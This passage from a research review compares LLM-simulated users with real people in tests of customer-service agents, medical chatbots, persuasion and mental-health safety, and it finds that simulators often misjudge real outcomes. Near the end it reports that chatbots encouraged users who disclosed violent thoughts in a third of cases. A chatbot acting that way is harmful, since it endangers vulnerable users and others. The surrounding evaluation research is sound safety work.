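| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a new approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and rarely showed annoyance. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, so a company relying on a simulator could release an agent that fails more of its customers than expected. Simulators also rated the service too generously, and GPT-5.1 greatly overrated how human the agent seemed.

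Better models didn't reliably make better simulators. Zhou and colleagues also rewrote one simulator's prompt to correct the differences from people that they had found. Some of its behavior became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on τ-bench's shopping tasks with an older agent, GPT-4o. Changing only the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. With real American users, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulations predicted the agent's success less accurately for the second group, and a benchmark with one generic simulated customer would not reveal the gap between the groups.

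Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulation made the hardest tasks look harder than they were. People completed 30.8% of the tasks that simulated customers failed in all five attempts. Some of that difference probably comes from selecting tasks based on those failures. If simulated customers have a true success rate of 20% on a task, they will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, and it would then count as one of the hardest.

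### Students and patients

Simulated users did better in *SimulatorArena*, by Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), which has 909 conversations between people and nine models about math problems or writing documents. GPT-4o played each person in a new conversation, and a model rated the assistant. With a basic prompt, the simulated students wrote about 90 words per message, compared with 16 for people. When the prompt described each person's habits, such as message length and how they ask for clarification, this fell to about 24.

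These profiles also raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings of the assistants from 0.61 to 0.77 for math and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. A simulated math conversation cost 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a human one. But the researchers extracted each profile from the real conversation that the simulator was meant to match. A developer testing a new assistant would have to use profiles from earlier users, which might no longer fit.

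Simulated users can give misleading results, as a medical study shows. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of symptoms and asked them what might be wrong and what care they needed. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would use at home, usually a search engine. The researchers then replaced the people with simulated patients who consulted the same chatbots.

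| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the chatbots | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were less likely to name a relevant condition than people without one. Across the ten medical scenarios, the simulated patients' success at naming conditions was unrelated to people's, so the simulation also failed to show which cases were difficult for people.

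Real users often left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message lacked information the chatbot needed. Users also failed to pick the right suggestion from those the chatbot offered. All three chatbots are now old, and a better one might ask more questions. But a developer couldn't find out whether those questions helped by testing the chatbot on a simulated patient that describes its symptoms clearly.

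### Changing someone's mind

Trust and persuasion are harder to simulate than the medical study's questions, which had correct answers, because the outcome is a change in the person. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared models with people in an earlier experiment, which showed participants the start of an AI's answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. The experiment varied the question's topic and how confident the wording was. The best model's estimates of how often people relied on the answer were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of the differences between topics were off by 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 for assuming that topic made no difference. The study tested only open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so stronger ones may do better.

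In 2024, Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness* compared arguments written by people and by Claude models on 28 policy topics. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it, and rated it again. Anthropic also tried having models do the rating, but the models' scores "did not correlate well" with people's. It suggested that models might favor their own arguments, agree with whatever they read, or lack the social understanding the task requires.

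A later experiment measured how much simulated people overreact. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) had chatbots encourage environmentally friendly behavior in about 1,200 real Americans, 1,200 simulated versions of those people and 1,200 invented people. After a conversation with a chatbot that didn't tailor its messages, support for climate policies rose by about 1.4 points out of 100 among the real people, 5.0 among their simulated versions and 10.1 among the invented people.

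Doudkin and colleagues had used 15,000 simulated conversations to choose four persuasion strategies from a longer list. In an analysis that pooled the real, simulated and invented participants, the three strategies based on psychological theory did not significantly outperform letting the model argue without a set strategy, on belief in climate change or support for policies. The researchers didn't test the rejected strategies on people, so nobody knows whether one of them would have worked better.

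*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change their mind. Eight models judged 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. They had to judge each reply as if they were the original poster. GPT-5.5 did best, with an error rate of about 41%, compared with 50% for guessing. GLM-4.7 mostly erred by refusing to be persuaded and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by giving in, so, as with survey experiments, no fixed correction would work for every model. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post.

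Those results may make the models look worse than they are. Predicting one stranger's reaction is hard for anyone, and the study didn't measure how well other people would predict the same reactions.

Evidence in favor of simulation mostly concerns the persuader's behavior. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a model debated real people and simulated versions built from their profiles, and a judge model gave it similar scores in both cases (7.85 and 7.50 on the main measure). This suggests the persuader behaved similarly, but it doesn't show that the people and their simulations changed their minds to the same degree. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations to see which persuasive techniques five models use when users only want information or advice. Recruiting people for that many conversations would be expensive, and answering the question doesn't require persuading anyone.

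One way to improve simulated persuasion is to keep the simulated person's belief separate from what it says. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulator that splits each message from the persuader into individual points, updates a numerical belief, and then writes a reply. The simulator can therefore write an agreeable reply without changing its belief. Data on people are still needed to set the size of each update.

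### Effects that take weeks

Even experiments with people usually measure beliefs right after a conversation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which studied 1,035 people in manipulative conversations with a model, lists this among its limitations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) followed up with people after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect on their opinions remained.

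A researcher could tell a simulated user that a month has passed and ask the same questions again, but the answers would be the model's prediction of how people forget. A real person spends that month talking to friends, reading the news and perhaps returning to the chatbot every night, while the simulation includes only the events that the researcher or the model adds.

Emotional dependence raises the same problem. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tests chatbots on simulated users who believe that they are in a relationship with the chatbot. The prompt keeps this belief fixed and gives new instructions at each level of distress. At the mild level, for example, the user mentions ignoring a friend's call to keep chatting. This is a sensible way to test how a chatbot responds to growing distress, but it can't show whether the chatbot causes the distress, because the prompt dictates the increase.

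### Tests too dangerous to run on people

Researchers cannot ethically encourage delusions in patients to see which chatbot makes them worse, so simulation may be the only practical way to test such cases at scale before release. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) uses simulated users with conditions such as depression and psychosis, including one who gradually tries to make the chatbot their main emotional support. *SimAI* (2026) put 42 simulated vulnerable users through long conversations with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and limits its claims to how the models behaved with simulated users, not real patients.

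A bad result in a test with simulated users is more informative than a good one. If a chatbot tells a simulated patient to stop taking medication, the developer can fix the problem without first proving that a real patient would obey. If the chatbot makes no dangerous mistakes in 1,000 independent conversations, its failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But that limit applies only to conversations like the simulated ones, and real patients may express delusions in ways the simulator never produces.

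Psychologists who play vulnerable users can provide a partial check, and researchers have already used them to test chatbots. They know how patients talk, and the tests put nobody vulnerable at risk. But psychologists can't play these roles thousands of times, and bad advice doesn't harm them, so these tests, like those with simulated users, show only how the chatbot behaves and not how it affects vulnerable people.

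### What follow-up after release can add

*DelusionEval* (2026) reviews earlier tests of delusion-related behavior and notes that none used real conversations between users and chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations in which users showed signs of delusional thinking. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Developers can use logs like these to find situations their simulated users should have covered, but not to estimate how common the problem is, because the researchers studied only users who already had it.

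Developers can also test an assistant on messages from real users. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) studied people who learned the board game Othello with an AI assistant. Simulated players named exact board positions more often than people did, even when the model simulating them had seen examples of real messages. The researchers therefore replayed real participants' messages to the assistant. This works for testing the assistant's next reply, but if that reply differs from the original, the person might have responded differently, so a replayed conversation soon becomes unrealistic.

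Some harms are too rare to detect in any study before release. If a chatbot triggers a crisis in 1 of every 10,000 users, there is about a 90% chance that a trial of 1,000 people would include no cases. A million users would include about 100, but other users would have a crisis anyway. To estimate how many crises the new version causes, a company could first release it to a random half of its users and compare the two halves. If 150 of 500,000 people with the new version had a crisis, compared with 100 of the same number with the old one, the difference would probably not be due to chance.

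The company would have to find out about those crises, many of which would happen after the user had closed the chat. Logs might show that someone stopped writing, but not whether they had recovered, switched to another chatbot or been taken to a hospital. To learn that, the company would need to ask users for consent and contact them weeks later.
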